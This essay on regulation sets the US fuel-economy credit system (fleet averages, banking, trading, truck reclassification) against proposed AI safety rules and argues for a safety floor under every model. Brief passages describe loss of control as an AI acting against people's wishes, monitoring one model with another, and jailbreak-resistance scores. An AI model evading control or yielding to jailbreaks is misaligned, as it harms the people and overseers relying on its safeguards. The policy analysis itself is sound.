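| Harm | Does cutting it in one model lower the total? | Does it matter which model causes it? | Can regulators measure it on one scale? | Could one failure be intolerable? |
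|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Yes | Hardly | Yes, in kilowatt-hours | No |
| Factual errors | Yes | Often, because people rely on different models | Only for errors of similar seriousness | Rarely |
| Mass fraud | Partly, because criminals can switch models | Hardly | Roughly, in money lost | No |
| Help with biological weapons | Hardly, because an attacker needs only one model | No | No | Yes |
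| Loss of control | Yes, if the failures are independent | Yes, because a more capable model is harder to stop | No | Yes |

Energy use is the best candidate for a fleet average. A kilowatt-hour saved by a small model offsets one used by a large model, at least if both run on the same electricity grid. But a regulator worried about total energy use should cap it directly, because the total could rise even as energy per request fell, if the number of requests grew fast enough. People who live near a data centre might also need local limits, as people near a power plant do.

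An average error rate can hide the factual errors that matter most. Suppose a developer's general assistant answers 900 million questions and gets 1 percent wrong, while its medical assistant answers 100 million and gets 5 percent wrong. The average error rate is 1.4 percent. If the developer halves the general assistant's error rate, the average falls to 0.95 percent, but the medical assistant still gets 5 percent wrong. Its users, like people in the more dangerous car, are no safer. Averaging makes more sense among models that do the same job for the same people, much as the states' model rule allowed it among units at one plant.

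Fraud losses are easy to add up across models, and it makes no difference to the victim which model wrote the scam email. But if a developer adds filters to one model that fraudsters use and leaves a similar one unfiltered, the fraudsters may switch to the second. The developer's average score on a test of resistance to fraud would improve while the losses stayed the same. A limit on total fraud losses from all of a developer's models would avoid this problem, because it would still count the losses after the switch. Enforcing it would require tracing each fraud to a developer, which is difficult when a scam email carries no mark of the model that wrote it.

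Help with biological weapons meets almost none of the conditions for offsetting. The harm is the same whichever model helped the attacker, but that doesn't justify averaging risk across models, because an attacker needs only one that will help. If nine of a developer's models refuse and a tenth explains how to make a pathogen more infectious, the nine refusals don't protect anyone.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. A safer model could in theory offset a more dangerous one's risk of this, but only if their failures were independent, which is unlikely for models from one company. A safe model can directly reduce another's risk only by monitoring it and stopping it when it misbehaves. That monitoring is a safeguard on the dangerous model, so a test of that model should include it.

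### The argument for a floor under every model

A per-model rule puts a floor under every model, however safe the developer's others are. The argument for having one runs as follows:

1. A biological attack or a loss of control could do harm that nobody could reverse or pay for.
2. Making one model safer does little to stop a different model from causing that harm.
3. Nobody can measure these risks well enough to confirm that an improvement in one model makes up for a danger in another.
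4. A regulator can test whether a particular model, with its safeguards, gives dangerous help or evades control in specified situations.
5. For these harms, the law should therefore require every model to pass by itself.

The claim that nobody could pay for the harm has a precedent in nuclear power. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare a reactor meltdown with a takeover by a misaligned AI, since either could exceed an industry's ability to compensate the victims. A 1957 US law caps what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident, but they point out that the cap does not limit the harm. A carmaker that misses its fuel target can make up for it by selling cars that burn less the next year, but a developer whose model helped cause an epidemic would have no comparable remedy.

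The claim that one model's safety does little about another's danger is strong for misuse but weaker for accidents, which can be independent. If regulators could estimate accident risks accurately, a limit on total risk might be enough, and a floor for each model would sometimes force a developer to pay for an expensive improvement when a cheaper one would work as well. For accidents, the case for a floor depends mostly on how poor the estimates are.

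A floor also depends on imperfect tests, but an error does less damage under a floor than under a rule that allows offsetting. If a test makes Haiku look safer than it is, the public faces more risk from Haiku under either rule. With offsetting, the developer could also use the false credit to release a more dangerous version of Mythos.

The argument doesn't support a floor for everything. Energy use doesn't need one, and a floor for factual errors makes sense mainly where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. A floor also doesn't limit the combined risk of many models that each barely pass.

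### Models that reduce harm

Some models prevent harm, for instance by finding software flaws so that people can fix them before criminals find them. A developer might then say that its models make the world safer overall, even though one of them is dangerous, and that a safety floor for each model would make everyone worse off by blocking the dangerous one. This objection is much harder to answer than the one about cost, because a model that helps fix flaws can lower the risk from other models, whereas a fuel-efficient car doesn't remove carbon dioxide from the air.

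Anthropic reasoned along these lines in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to selected organisations that build or maintain important software. It argued that the model's dangerous abilities were also valuable for defence, and that defenders should have a head start before such models became common.

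In this case the danger and the benefit came from the same model, so Anthropic didn't need to count another product's safety in its favor. It could compare Mythos Preview's benefits with its risks, and it improved the balance by choosing who could use the model. A floor based only on tests with unrestricted access might have blocked the whole project, while one based on tests of each form of access could have stopped a public release and still allowed the restricted one.

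The argument is weaker when the benefit comes from a different model. Suppose one model raises the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack by 1 percentage point, and another lowers it by 1.5 points by helping defenders. Together they reduce the risk by half a point, but if the developer withdrew the dangerous model and kept the defensive one, the reduction would be 1.5 points. The combined reduction is therefore a reason to keep the defensive model, but not the dangerous one.

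That changes if the two models can't be separated. The developer may have trained the defensive model on the dangerous one's outputs, or may need the dangerous one's revenue to pay for the defensive work. Needing the outputs could justify keeping the dangerous model inside the company under strict security, but not selling it to everyone. The revenue argument is weaker, because a company could make it about any profitable product, and a government that wanted the defensive work could pay for it directly.

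Defensive benefits are also hard to count. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, and a leak before then is dangerous. Having fewer software flaws would do little to reduce the risk from biological weapons, so a developer could not fairly use that benefit to offset that risk. Counting the benefits to defenders would lower Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $68 billion a year in added harm, perhaps by a lot, but the company that knew the most about those benefits would also want to sell the model.

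A strict floor could still do harm if it delayed defenders' access to a model when attackers were about to get similar abilities from another developer. Car-safety law handles this kind of conflict with temporary exemptions. The Secretary of Transportation can exempt vehicles from a crash standard after publishing the application, inviting comments and finding that the exemption is in the public interest. One ground is that the exemption would help develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering that vehicle's safety. Another is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. On either ground, a manufacturer can sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

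An AI regulator could similarly exempt a model like Mythos Preview for named users and a fixed period. The developer would have to show that this model's benefits justified its risks, and the regulator could withdraw the exemption if the fixes didn't arrive.

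## How fleet averages and credits work in fuel-economy law

The US fuel-economy programme, CAFE, should be a favourable case for letting one product offset another, because fuel use meets the conditions for averaging about as well as anything does. But carmakers earned some of their credits in ways that saved hardly any fuel, and in 2025 Congress removed the penalties that made credits worth buying. A law that gave AI developers safety credits would probably have both problems.

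### What a carmaker has to achieve

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 required passenger cars to average 18 miles per gallon (mpg) in model year 1978 and 27.5 mpg by 1985. NHTSA set separate, weaker standards for light trucks, which include pickups, vans and many SUVs. In model year 2001, each carmaker's cars had to average 27.5 mpg and its trucks 20.7.

The law divides a carmaker's vehicles into three fleets: domestic cars, imported cars and light trucks. A car counts as domestic if at least 75 percent of its value comes from North America. Congress separated domestic from imported cars to keep American firms from meeting the standard by importing small cars instead of building them at home.

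Each year EPA calculates every fleet's average fuel economy from laboratory tests and production figures, and NHTSA compares it with the fleet's required level. That level used to be the same for every carmaker. Under a 2007 law, each vehicle has its own target based on its footprint, and the fleet's required level is the average of those targets, weighted by production. *Evaluating New Policy Instruments of the Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards* (Kiso, 2017) lists the results for the largest carmakers. In model year 2014, General Motors' trucks had to average 24.4 mpg and achieved 25.3, while Honda's had to average 28.1 and achieved 29.8.

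### Why the average is harmonic

If a carmaker sells equal numbers of a 40-mpg car and a 25-mpg car, the ordinary average is 32.5 mpg, but its CAFE average is 30.8 mpg.

To see why, let each car travel 10,000 miles. The first burns 250 gallons and the second burns 400, so together they use 650 gallons to cover 20,000 miles, which is 30.8 mpg. At the ordinary average of 32.5 mpg, they would use only 615 gallons. The ordinary average is wrong for a law meant to limit fuel use because miles per gallon puts fuel in the denominator. Europeans measure litres per 100 kilometres, which puts fuel in the numerator, so an ordinary average works.

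If a fleet has n₁ vehicles that get m₁ mpg, n₂ that get m₂, and so on, its harmonic average is the total number of vehicles divided by (n₁/m₁ + n₂/m₂ + …). Each term in the brackets is the fuel one group of vehicles burns when every vehicle in it travels a mile. The calculation assumes that all vehicles travel equally far, though people drive trucks somewhat more than cars.

The harmonic average also limits how much a few extremely efficient cars can help. If nine cars get 30 mpg and a tenth is rated at 328 mpg, the ordinary average is almost 60 mpg, but the harmonic average is only 33, because raising the rating of a car that already burns very little fuel saves little more.

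### Earning and using credits

A fleet that beats its required level earns one credit for each tenth of a mile per gallon, multiplied by the number of vehicles. A fleet of 100,000 cars that beats its level by 1 mpg earns a million credits. The U.S. Code and NHTSA's regulations have allowed a carmaker to use them in four ways:

| Use | Limit |
|---|---|
| Carry forward to a later year | Up to five model years |
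| Carry back to cover an earlier shortfall | Up to three model years |
| Transfer to another of the firm's own fleets | Can raise that fleet's average by at most 2 mpg |
| Sell to another carmaker | No such cap if the buyer uses them for the same kind of fleet |

Carmakers could already move credits between years before 2007. A law passed that year let them carry credits forward for five years instead of three. It also let them transfer credits between their own fleets and trade them with other carmakers, starting with credits from model year 2011. Transferred credits could raise a fleet's average by at most 1 mpg at first, and the limit reached 2 mpg in 2018.

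Toyota's 2014 results, which Kiso also lists, show how a transfer could work. Its imported cars, about 933,000 of them, averaged 42.8 mpg against a required 35.0, a surplus of nearly 73 million credits. Its trucks, about 773,000 of them, averaged 25.7 mpg against a required 26.6, a shortfall of roughly 7 million credits.

But the two kinds of credit don't represent the same amount of fuel. Improving a vehicle from 25 to 26 mpg saves about two and a half times as much fuel per mile as improving one from 40 to 41. NHTSA therefore converts credits when they move between fleets or firms, so that the fuel saved in one covers the extra fuel burned in the other. Toyota would have needed a little over two import-car credits for each truck credit, or somewhat more after adjusting for the longer distances trucks travel. It could still have covered the truck shortfall with about a quarter of its import-car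 surplus.

NHTSA can do this conversion only because all the credits stand for gallons.

### The minimum for domestic cars

Each carmaker's domestic cars must also meet a minimum average of 27.5 mpg or 92 percent of the average that NHTSA projects for all carmakers' passenger cars, whichever is higher. To reach this minimum, a firm can use only credits that its domestic cars earned in other years, not credits it has bought or earned from its trucks or imported cars.

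If a firm's domestic cars averaged 35 mpg against a standard of 40 and a minimum of 37, the firm could buy credits to cover the gap from 37 to 40 but not the gap from 35 to 37. Congress added the minimum to protect the production of efficient cars in the United States, which a firm could otherwise have abandoned by buying credits. The public had an interest in where a firm built its efficient cars as well as in how much fuel they saved, and credits could make up only for the fuel.

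### How much trading saves

Kiso simulated the American car market to estimate the effects of footprint targets, transfers and trading. The simulation covers 457 vehicle models from model year 2001 and uses survey data on 5,884 households that had bought one of them. Kiso first estimated how price, fuel economy and other features influenced which vehicles households bought and how far they drove. Kiso then used the simulation to predict what carmakers would build and households would buy under different versions of CAFE.

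Trading credits between firms lowered the industry's total compliance costs by $110 million to $140 million, because carmakers that could improve fuel economy cheaply made more of the improvements. Letting carmakers transfer credits between their own car and truck fleets, without trading, cut petrol use by 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Carmakers made their trucks more efficient and their cars less efficient, which saved fuel overall because people drive trucks further.

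The saving from trading is small. The six largest carmakers sold about 14 million vehicles in 2001, so the saving comes to less than $10 per vehicle. Stricter standards would probably have increased the saving, because carmakers would have had more expensive improvements to avoid.

Kiso also adjusted the rules so that every version produced almost the same average fuel economy. That is the right way to compare costs, but adding trading to an existing standard can raise fuel use unless the legislature tightens the standard at the same time. When a firm beats the standard, its cars save extra fuel, and trading lets it sell that surplus as credits to another firm whose cars then burn more.

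### Credits for fuel that nobody saved

In 1988 Congress decided to reward carmakers for vehicles that could run on alternative fuels. The most popular were flexible-fuel vehicles, which can burn either petrol or E85, a blend of up to 85 percent ethanol. The law rated these vehicles generously, counting a gallon of E85 as only 0.15 gallons of fuel, since the rest wasn't petroleum, and assuming that drivers would use E85 for half their miles.

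A truck that got 20 mpg on petrol and 15 on E85, for example, had its E85 figure divided by 0.15, which raised it to 100 mpg. The truck's rating was the harmonic average of 20 and 100, or 33.3 mpg, two-thirds higher than its petrol mileage. Most owners filled up with petrol, and few stations sold E85, so the truck usually still got 20 mpg.

Soren Anderson and James Sallee studied this loophole in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (2011). Making a vehicle flexible-fuel cost about $100 to $200. Congress had limited the benefit to 1.2 mpg per fleet, but some carmakers used the loophole without reaching the limit. Anderson and Sallee reasoned that such a firm could raise its average either by making more vehicles flexible-fuel or by improving actual fuel economy. It would have shifted toward whichever was cheaper, so the two must have cost about the same at the margin.

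This let them estimate the cost of real improvements, which carmakers don't publish. They found that tightening the standard by 1 mpg would have cost $9 to $27 per vehicle. Even at that low cost, carmakers used the loophole to replace some real improvements with a change that saved almost no fuel. Congress phased out the flexible-fuel bonus by model year 2020.

Electric cars received a similar bonus. To include them in a fleet average, regulators need their electricity use converted into gallons, which the US Department of Energy does with a formula. For about two decades, that formula included a "fuel content factor" that divided by the same 0.15, which multiplied an electric car's rating by almost seven. A car that used 250 watt-hours per mile counted as 328 mpg. Removing only that factor would have lowered its rating to about 49 mpg.

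The factor greatly increased the credits an electric car could earn. If an electric-car maker had to average 45 mpg, and a rival's cars averaged 30 mpg but needed to average 32, the calculated fuel savings from one electric car would offset the shortfall of about nine of the rival's cars with the factor, and slightly less than one without it.

Environmentalists had long criticised these ratings as unrealistically high, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Rescinding Rule Incentivizing EV Production So Automakers Meet Fuel Economy Requirements* (2026). DOE removed the factor in February 2026, after a federal appeals court ruled that the department had no authority to include it. The department had already changed other parts of the formula, so current ratings differ from those in this example.

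### Who sells credits, and for how much

A company that makes only electric cars earns credits on every car it sells and doesn't need them to comply. In 2024, Tesla reported $2.76 billion of revenue from regulatory credits and a net profit of about $7 billion. Not all of the credit revenue came from CAFE, because Tesla also sells credits under other emissions programmes, including California's and Europe's.

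These sales have since collapsed. 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*, gives Tesla's gross margin on cars for the third quarter of 2026 as 18.5 percent with credits and 18.1 percent without them, on revenue of about $20.56 billion. That implies roughly $100 million of credits, compared with $417 million in the same quarter of 2025. Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026) attributes the fall in Tesla's operating income partly to lower credit revenue. Castillo (2026), in *CAFE Rollback Cuts Fuel Economy Rules as Gas Hits $4.47*, reports that Rivian, a much smaller maker of electric vehicles, lost about $100 million when the government stopped fining carmakers.

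### What happened when the penalties ended

A carmaker that missed its required level and had no credits used to pay a penalty for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short, multiplied by the number of vehicles in the fleet. The rate was $5.50 for model year 2014. Fiat Chrysler's trucks fell 0.8 mpg short that year, which without credits would have cost $44 a truck, or about $64 million in all. Several European luxury carmakers paid penalties year after year and treated them as a cost of doing business. By model year 2024 the rate had risen to $17. CBT News cites reports from June 2023 that General Motors and Stellantis, Fiat Chrysler's successor, had paid $363 million in penalties.

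The penalty also capped credit prices, because a carmaker had no reason to pay more for credits than in fines. In July 2025, Congress reduced the penalty to zero as part of a budget package, as Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) reports. The standards remained law, but carmakers no longer had a reason to buy CAFE credits. In February 2026, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed the separate federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, which had their own credits. Both changes probably contributed to Tesla's lower sales, but the quarterly figures don't show how much each contributed.

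The change also applied to cars already on the road. NHTSA told carmakers it would not collect penalties for model years 2022 to 2024, and Particle.news' *Trump Administration Eliminates Retroactive CAFE Fines for 2022–2024 Model Years* puts the industry's saving at about $200 million. A firm that had already bought credits to cover a 2022 shortfall had therefore spent money it could have saved by waiting.

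### The 2025 proposal and the 2026 rule

In December 2025 NHTSA proposed to lower the fuel-economy standards starting with model year 2022 and to end credit trading between carmakers from model year 2028. PolicyRisk's *Government Ditches EV Dreams for Crappier Gas Mileage by 2031* explains that, under the proposal, carmakers could still transfer credits between their own fleets and carry them between years. The statute requires NHTSA to allow transfers but only permits it to set up trading, so the agency could end trading without an act of Congress.

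NHTSA (2025) gave three reasons for ending credit trading. It said that trading had produced a "windfall" for companies that make only electric cars, and that the firms buying credits spent money they could have invested in their own petrol cars. It also said that the very high ratings of electric cars had entered the baseline for later standards, which made those standards harder for petrol cars to meet. The U.S. Department of Transportation argued that trading had "artificially propped up the EV industry at the expense of traditional automakers".

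The windfall complaint has some merit where the credits came from an inflated rating, but the Department of Energy could fix the rating without ending trading. The argument about investment is weaker. A carmaker buys credits when they cost less than improving its own cars, so under the same standard and penalties, a ban on trading would leave it with less money. Kiso's simulation also suggests this. The baseline problem comes from how NHTSA set the standards. The law forbids the agency to consider electric cars or credit trading when it sets them, as NHTSA (2025) had stressed in an interpretation that June. The agency could follow that rule and still let carmakers trade.

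NHTSA proposed ending credit trading with model year 2028, but the proposal is not proof that trading will end then, because the final rule may differ. NHTSA's administrator signed the final rule on 25 September 2026. The summary in NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) refers to changes in vehicle classification and "other compliance pathways" but does not specifically mention credit trading. The rule amends part 536 of the regulations, which covers transfers and trading, but the amendments could either abolish trading or make smaller changes. The proposed date may also have changed. NHTSA had proposed to reclassify some light trucks as cars from 2028 as well, and ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers* (2026) reports that the final rule delays this to 2030.

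Under the new rule, NHTSA expects new vehicles to average about 34.9 mpg in model year 2031, compared with 50.4 under the Biden administration's standards and about 30.1 in 2024. The Transportation Department estimates that the change will make an average new vehicle $1,300 cheaper. The Environmental Defense Fund replied that drivers would spend an average of $1,600 more on petrol, a figure that Roll Call traces to NHTSA's own analysis. The Center for Biological Diversity argues in *Trump Administration Guts Mile-Per-Gallon Auto Rule* (2026) that the rule is illegal because the law requires the "maximum feasible" standard. These critics object mainly to the weaker targets, not to credit trading.

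Lower standards also affect credits that carmakers have already earned. A fleet that missed its old standard for 2022 may have beaten the new one, leaving fewer shortfalls and potentially more surplus to cover them. But this hardly matters as long as the penalty for a shortfall is zero. Experts interviewed for Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* called the new standards "seemingly inconsequential".

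### Banking credit from cautious years

Suppose an AI law limited each developer's total risk of causing a severe harm to 0.5 percent a year, and gave the developer one safety credit for every 0.01 percentage point below the limit. Nobody has tried this, so we have to predict its effects partly from how carmakers responded to fuel-economy law and partly from how AI risk differs from fuel use.

A developer that stayed at 0.1 percent for five years would bank 200 credits. Under CAFE's five-year rule, it could then use them all on one release that raised its risk for a year to 2.5 percent, five times the normal limit.

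On paper the public would lose nothing, because the chance of at least one severe harm over the six years would be about 3 percent, the same as if the developer had stayed at 0.5 percent throughout. This is the best argument for banking, and it is correct if the estimates are accurate and every severe harm is equally bad.

If AI developers could save safety credits for later years, credits earned on weak models would offset risks from strong ones. Models become more capable, so a failure in the sixth year could do much more damage than one in the first. Risk estimates will also contain errors, and a developer could earn credit from a test that missed a danger and use it years later. Fuel economy offers no direct evidence for either problem, so both predictions rest on reasoning about AI.

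There is better evidence that companies would earn credits for things they were going to do anyway. Tesla had no petrol cars and would have made electric ones without CAFE, although the money from credits surely helped it grow. A young AI company might bank five years of credits for near-perfect safety simply because its first model wasn't ready. It could then use those credits at launch, when caution would matter most.

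### Borrowing against promised safeguards

CAFE lets a carmaker miss its required level this year and make up the shortfall with credits earned over the next three. A developer with the same right could run at 1.5 percent this year and promise to stay below about 0.17 percent for the next three, perhaps because it expected better safeguards by then.

A carmaker can make up for a fuel-economy shortfall in later years, but if an AI developer's model helped someone start an epidemic, three years of excellent safeguards afterward would not undo it.

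The developer might also never make up its shortfall. Under CAFE, Congress cancelled the penalties for 2022 to 2024 after carmakers had sold the cars, so any firm that had planned to cover a shortfall with later credits no longer had to. An AI developer could expect even more leniency, because many businesses might depend on the model it had released early by the time it had to make up the shortfall. A regulator would then have to choose between withdrawing that model and giving the company more time.

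Three years is also a very long time in AI. In eleven months, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, which it would not release to the public. A promise to have safeguards ready for the models of 2029 would cover systems that nobody has designed yet.

### Buying credit from a rival

If developers could trade credits, companies that make small, specialised models would probably sell them to frontier companies. For example, a firm that sells only translation models and has a yearly risk of 0.05 percent could sell 45 credits to a frontier developer, which could then have a yearly risk of 0.95 percent.

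Without trading, the two companies' combined risk would be at most about 0.55 percent; with trading, it would be about 1 percent. Each company would comply, yet the public would face almost twice the risk, because the frontier developer would be using an allowance that the translation firm never needed. The same arithmetic applies to any fixed limit with trading, including fuel-economy limits. A regulator could prevent this increase by lowering everyone's limit when trading began, but would have to know in advance how many unused credits there would be.

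Kiso's result suggests that a market in credits would direct safety work to the models that are cheapest to improve. In AI, those may well be small models with few dangerous abilities, while the strongest models have the hardest and most expensive safety problems. If so, the market would do least for the models that most need safety work. This cost pattern is an assumption, since nobody has measured safety costs the way Anderson and Sallee measured the cost of fuel economy.

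Under a trading system, a careful developer could earn money by selling credits to its competitors, as Tesla did with credits from its electric cars. That income could help a company that had held back a profitable model. But the competitors would be buying permission to take more risk. A government could reward caution without giving that permission by paying careful developers directly or taxing risky releases.

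The price of credits would also depend on the penalty. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so under a credit scheme with the same maximum, a developer would never pay more than $1 million for credits to avoid a violation. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the credits would be almost free. The European Union's fines of up to 3 percent of turnover would allow much higher prices. The evidence from cars that penalties affect demand for credits is fairly good. Luxury carmakers chose for years to pay fines rather than comply, and carmakers no longer had a reason to buy CAFE credits when the fine went to zero.

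### Earning credits for unused safeguards

Flexible-fuel vehicles provide the strongest evidence for any of these predictions. Carmakers built millions of vehicles with a feature that the fuel-economy formula rewarded but drivers seldom used. An AI developer could similarly earn credit for an optional restricted mode that users seldom turn on.

Suppose a model has a yearly risk of 1 percent in its normal mode and 0.1 percent in a restricted mode. If the law assumed that customers used each mode half the time, it might rate the model at 0.55 percent. The developer would then get credit for reducing risk by 0.45 percentage points, but the real risk would stay close to 1 percent because a person planning an attack would leave the restricted mode off.

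A regulator could try to measure how people use an AI model instead of assuming a figure. Measurement would have solved most of the flexible-fuel problem, which depended on how much ethanol drivers bought. It would help much less with misuse, because a single user out of millions can cause the harm, and a regulator can learn almost nothing about that person from the average customer's habits.

Safety credits would also need exchange rates. NHTSA can convert truck credits into car credits because both represent fuel, but even in fuel-economy law, carmakers gained a great deal from one badly chosen conversion factor, 0.15. An AI regulator would have to decide how much protection against cyberattacks makes up for weaker protection against biological weapons, or how many points on one test equal a point on another. Developers would focus their safety work wherever the conversion was most generous.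 The carmakers Anderson and Sallee studied exploited a generous conversion even though honest compliance would have cost them only a few dollars more per vehicle.

An AI law could usefully copy only one feature of CAFE, its minimum for domestic cars. A legislature that wanted to allow credits for some AI harms could require each model to meet a minimum without them, and let developers use credits only for the gap between that minimum and the full standard. For electricity use, the minimum could be low or absent. For help with biological weapons, it would have to be so close to the full standard that credits could cover almost nothing.

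## Reclassifying products to meet a weaker rule

A carmaker can get closer to meeting its fuel-economy standards without saving any fuel by moving a vehicle from its car fleet to its light-truck fleet, where the standard is weaker. Reclassification means designing or labelling a product so that it falls in a category with an easier rule, and it doesn't depend on credits. AI developers have similar opportunities, because whether the public gets a safety report on a model can depend on the model's label.

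### What makes a vehicle a light truck

US fuel-economy regulations call a light truck a "non-passenger automobile". Under the definition in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *Non-passenger automobile*), a vehicle can qualify through its function or its ability to drive off-road.

A vehicle passes the function test if it can carry more than ten people, provides temporary living quarters, has an open cargo bed, or has more space for cargo than for passengers. A vehicle with three rows of seats also passes if the seats fold away or come out to leave a flat cargo floor, which is how minivans count as trucks.

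For the off-road test, the vehicle needs either four-wheel drive or a gross weight rating (the most its maker says it may weigh when loaded) above 6,000 pounds, about 2,700 kilograms. It must also meet at least four of these five measurements:

| Measurement | Minimum | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Approach angle | 28 degrees | The steepest slope the front can meet without scraping |
| Breakover angle | 14 degrees | How sharp a ridge the vehicle can cross without scraping its underside |
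| Departure angle | 20 degrees | The steepest slope the rear can leave without scraping |
| Running clearance | 20 centimetres | The gap between the ground and the underside |
| Axle clearance | 18 centimetres | The gap between the ground and each axle |

Under these rules, an SUV with two rows of seats and a weight rating below 6,000 pounds is a car if it has two-wheel drive, while the four-wheel-drive version of the same model is a truck if it sits high enough. The measurements cover only the vehicle's shape, so an SUV can qualify as a truck even if it has ordinary road tyres and its owner never drives off-road.

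### What a carmaker gains from the label

Suppose a firm made 100,000 cars and 100,000 trucks that exactly met the 2001 standards of 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 mpg for trucks, and then added 20,000 small wagons that got 24 mpg. If the wagons counted as cars, the car average would fall to about 26.8 mpg and the firm would miss its standard. If they counted as trucks, the truck average would rise to about 21.2 mpg, and the firm could let its other trucks fall to about 20.1 mpg and still comply. The wagons would burn the same amount of petrol either way, but counting them as trucks would let the firm's other trucks burn more.

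Chrysler's PT Cruiser, which went on sale in 2000, was a small wagon that shared some parts with the company's Neon sedan. Until model year 2012, a vehicle with only two rows of seats counted as a light truck if its owner could remove the rear seats, using fittings from the manufacturer or simple tools such as a screwdriver, to leave a floor that was level all the way to the back. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser to pass this test because a small wagon that used less fuel than its pickups and SUVs would raise the average fuel economy of its trucks.

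From model year 2012, NHTSA accepted removable or folding seats only in vehicles with at least three rows. Chrysler had stopped making the PT Cruiser by then, so the company had used the earlier test, which allowed two rows, for the vehicle's entire production run.

Subaru used the off-road test instead. For model year 2005, it raised the Outback, previously classified as a car, to meet the test's clearance requirements, and even the sedan version was then classified as a light truck.

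NHTSA argued in its December 2025 proposal that the separate standards had changed the whole market by leading carmakers to almost eliminate station wagons, which count as cars, in favour of minivans and crossovers, which have similar uses but could count as trucks. The timing is consistent with this, but the agency was arguing for weaker standards, so it had a reason to emphasise their side effects. Families might have preferred minivans and SUVs even without the separate standards.

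### How much of the shift to trucks regulation explains

Resources, the magazine of the research organisation Resources for the Future, reports that in 2022, turning a car into a light truck earned a carmaker about $3,100 per vehicle in extra compliance credits. It compares this with the extra $8,900 or so that buyers were willing to pay for all-wheel drive, one of the main features that can move a vehicle into the truck category.

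Together, the two amounts give the carmaker a $12,000 incentive to make the change, about a quarter of it from regulation. That share is probably too high for a typical vehicle. The $3,100 is based on unchanged fuel economy, but all-wheel drive normally makes fuel economy worse and so reduces the credits. The $8,900 also leaves out what buyers would pay for other truck features, such as greater towing capacity.

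Even so, $3,100 per vehicle can decide a close case. A carmaker could justify a redesign that cost $7,000 per vehicle from the $8,900 alone, but one that cost $10,000 would be profitable only with the credits. Regulation therefore adds some trucks to the many that carmakers would have built without it.

Its effect should be strongest on features that buyers hardly notice. Suppose an all-wheel-drive wagon meets three of the five off-road measurements and misses the required running clearance by one centimetre. Few buyers would pay anything for that centimetre, but it would be worth about $3,100 to the carmaker. An observer could easily mistake the extra height for a styling choice.

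Larger vehicles also faced weaker standards, so a carmaker could gain by making a vehicle bigger without changing its category. Increasing its footprint from 45 to 55 square feet, roughly the difference between a Honda CR-V and a Range Rover, earned about $2,700 in credits, while buyers valued the extra size at about $12,000.

Between 2011 and 2022, cars fell from about 65 percent of sales to 40 percent, and the average footprint grew by about 4 percent. According to the EPA, these changes raised average emission rates by about 10 percent. According to Resources, the causes are hard to separate without knowing what carmakers would have built under different rules or for buyers with different tastes. Cuccio (2026), in *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule*, describes the gap between the two categories as a loophole in which most carmakers "found refuge". That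 fairly describes what the rules allowed, but the price estimates suggest that most of the demand for trucks came from buyers.

### The new definition

NHTSA's 2025 proposal would have changed the definition of a light truck from model year 2028. It would have revised the off-road measurements and the test for vehicles with three rows of seats, and added a "work factor". US rules for heavier trucks use this type of score, which is based on how much a vehicle can carry and tow. SlashGear's *US Officials Say This Vehicle Might Make A Comeback* reported that only off-road and cargo vehicles would count as light trucks, and that SUVs would be classed as passenger vehicles, like sedans.

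The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, carmakers' main trade group, supported the overall revision in its *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026) but asked NHTSA to modify the truck criteria and the fuel-economy targets that go with them. It called additional lead time for the new classification "an acute need".

The final rule of September 2026 changes the classification of cars and light trucks starting in 2030. According to ABC News, the Transportation Department said this will "eliminate the incentive to add equipment and alter designs for classification purposes". The department also said that the existing categories discouraged carmakers from making hatchbacks, wagons and smaller vehicles in general.

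The claim that the change will eliminate the incentive is too strong, because a carmaker with a vehicle near the boundary will have a reason to push it across as long as cars and trucks have different standards. A better definition can make that more expensive, for example by requiring that a truck be able to tow a heavy load rather than have removable seats. But it may take years to tell whether the new definition works. While the penalty for missing a standard stays at zero, the truck label is worth little under CAFE wherever the boundary lies.

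### When a model is "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models for software developers, in April 2025 without a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a company spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own card.

No law required a system card at the time, since California's SB 53 did not take effect until the following January. OpenAI was applying its own category to a voluntary practice. Some AI researchers accused the company of lowering its standards. TechCrunch's follow-up in May, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, reports a fuller answer from OpenAI, which accepted that GPT-4.1 was faster and performed better than its earlier model GPT-4o. But the company said GPT-4.1 added no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting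 with the model, so it didn't need the same safety reporting as more capable models.

That is a reasonable argument if the purpose of a system card is to warn the public about new dangerous capabilities. A full report on every small model would take staff time that might be better spent on the strongest ones. But GPT-4.1 was not a trivial update. OpenAI said in its launch post that the model was substantially better than GPT-4o at building websites, and paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites 80 percent of the time.

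A model can also be behind the frontier in capability and still have weak safeguards. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of whether a model resists "jailbreaks", or prompts meant to get around its safety training. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did better, as did the more capable o3. But GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on human-written jailbreak prompts. A company deciding in April whether to build a product on GPT-4.1 would have wanted both scores, whether or not the model was at the frontier.

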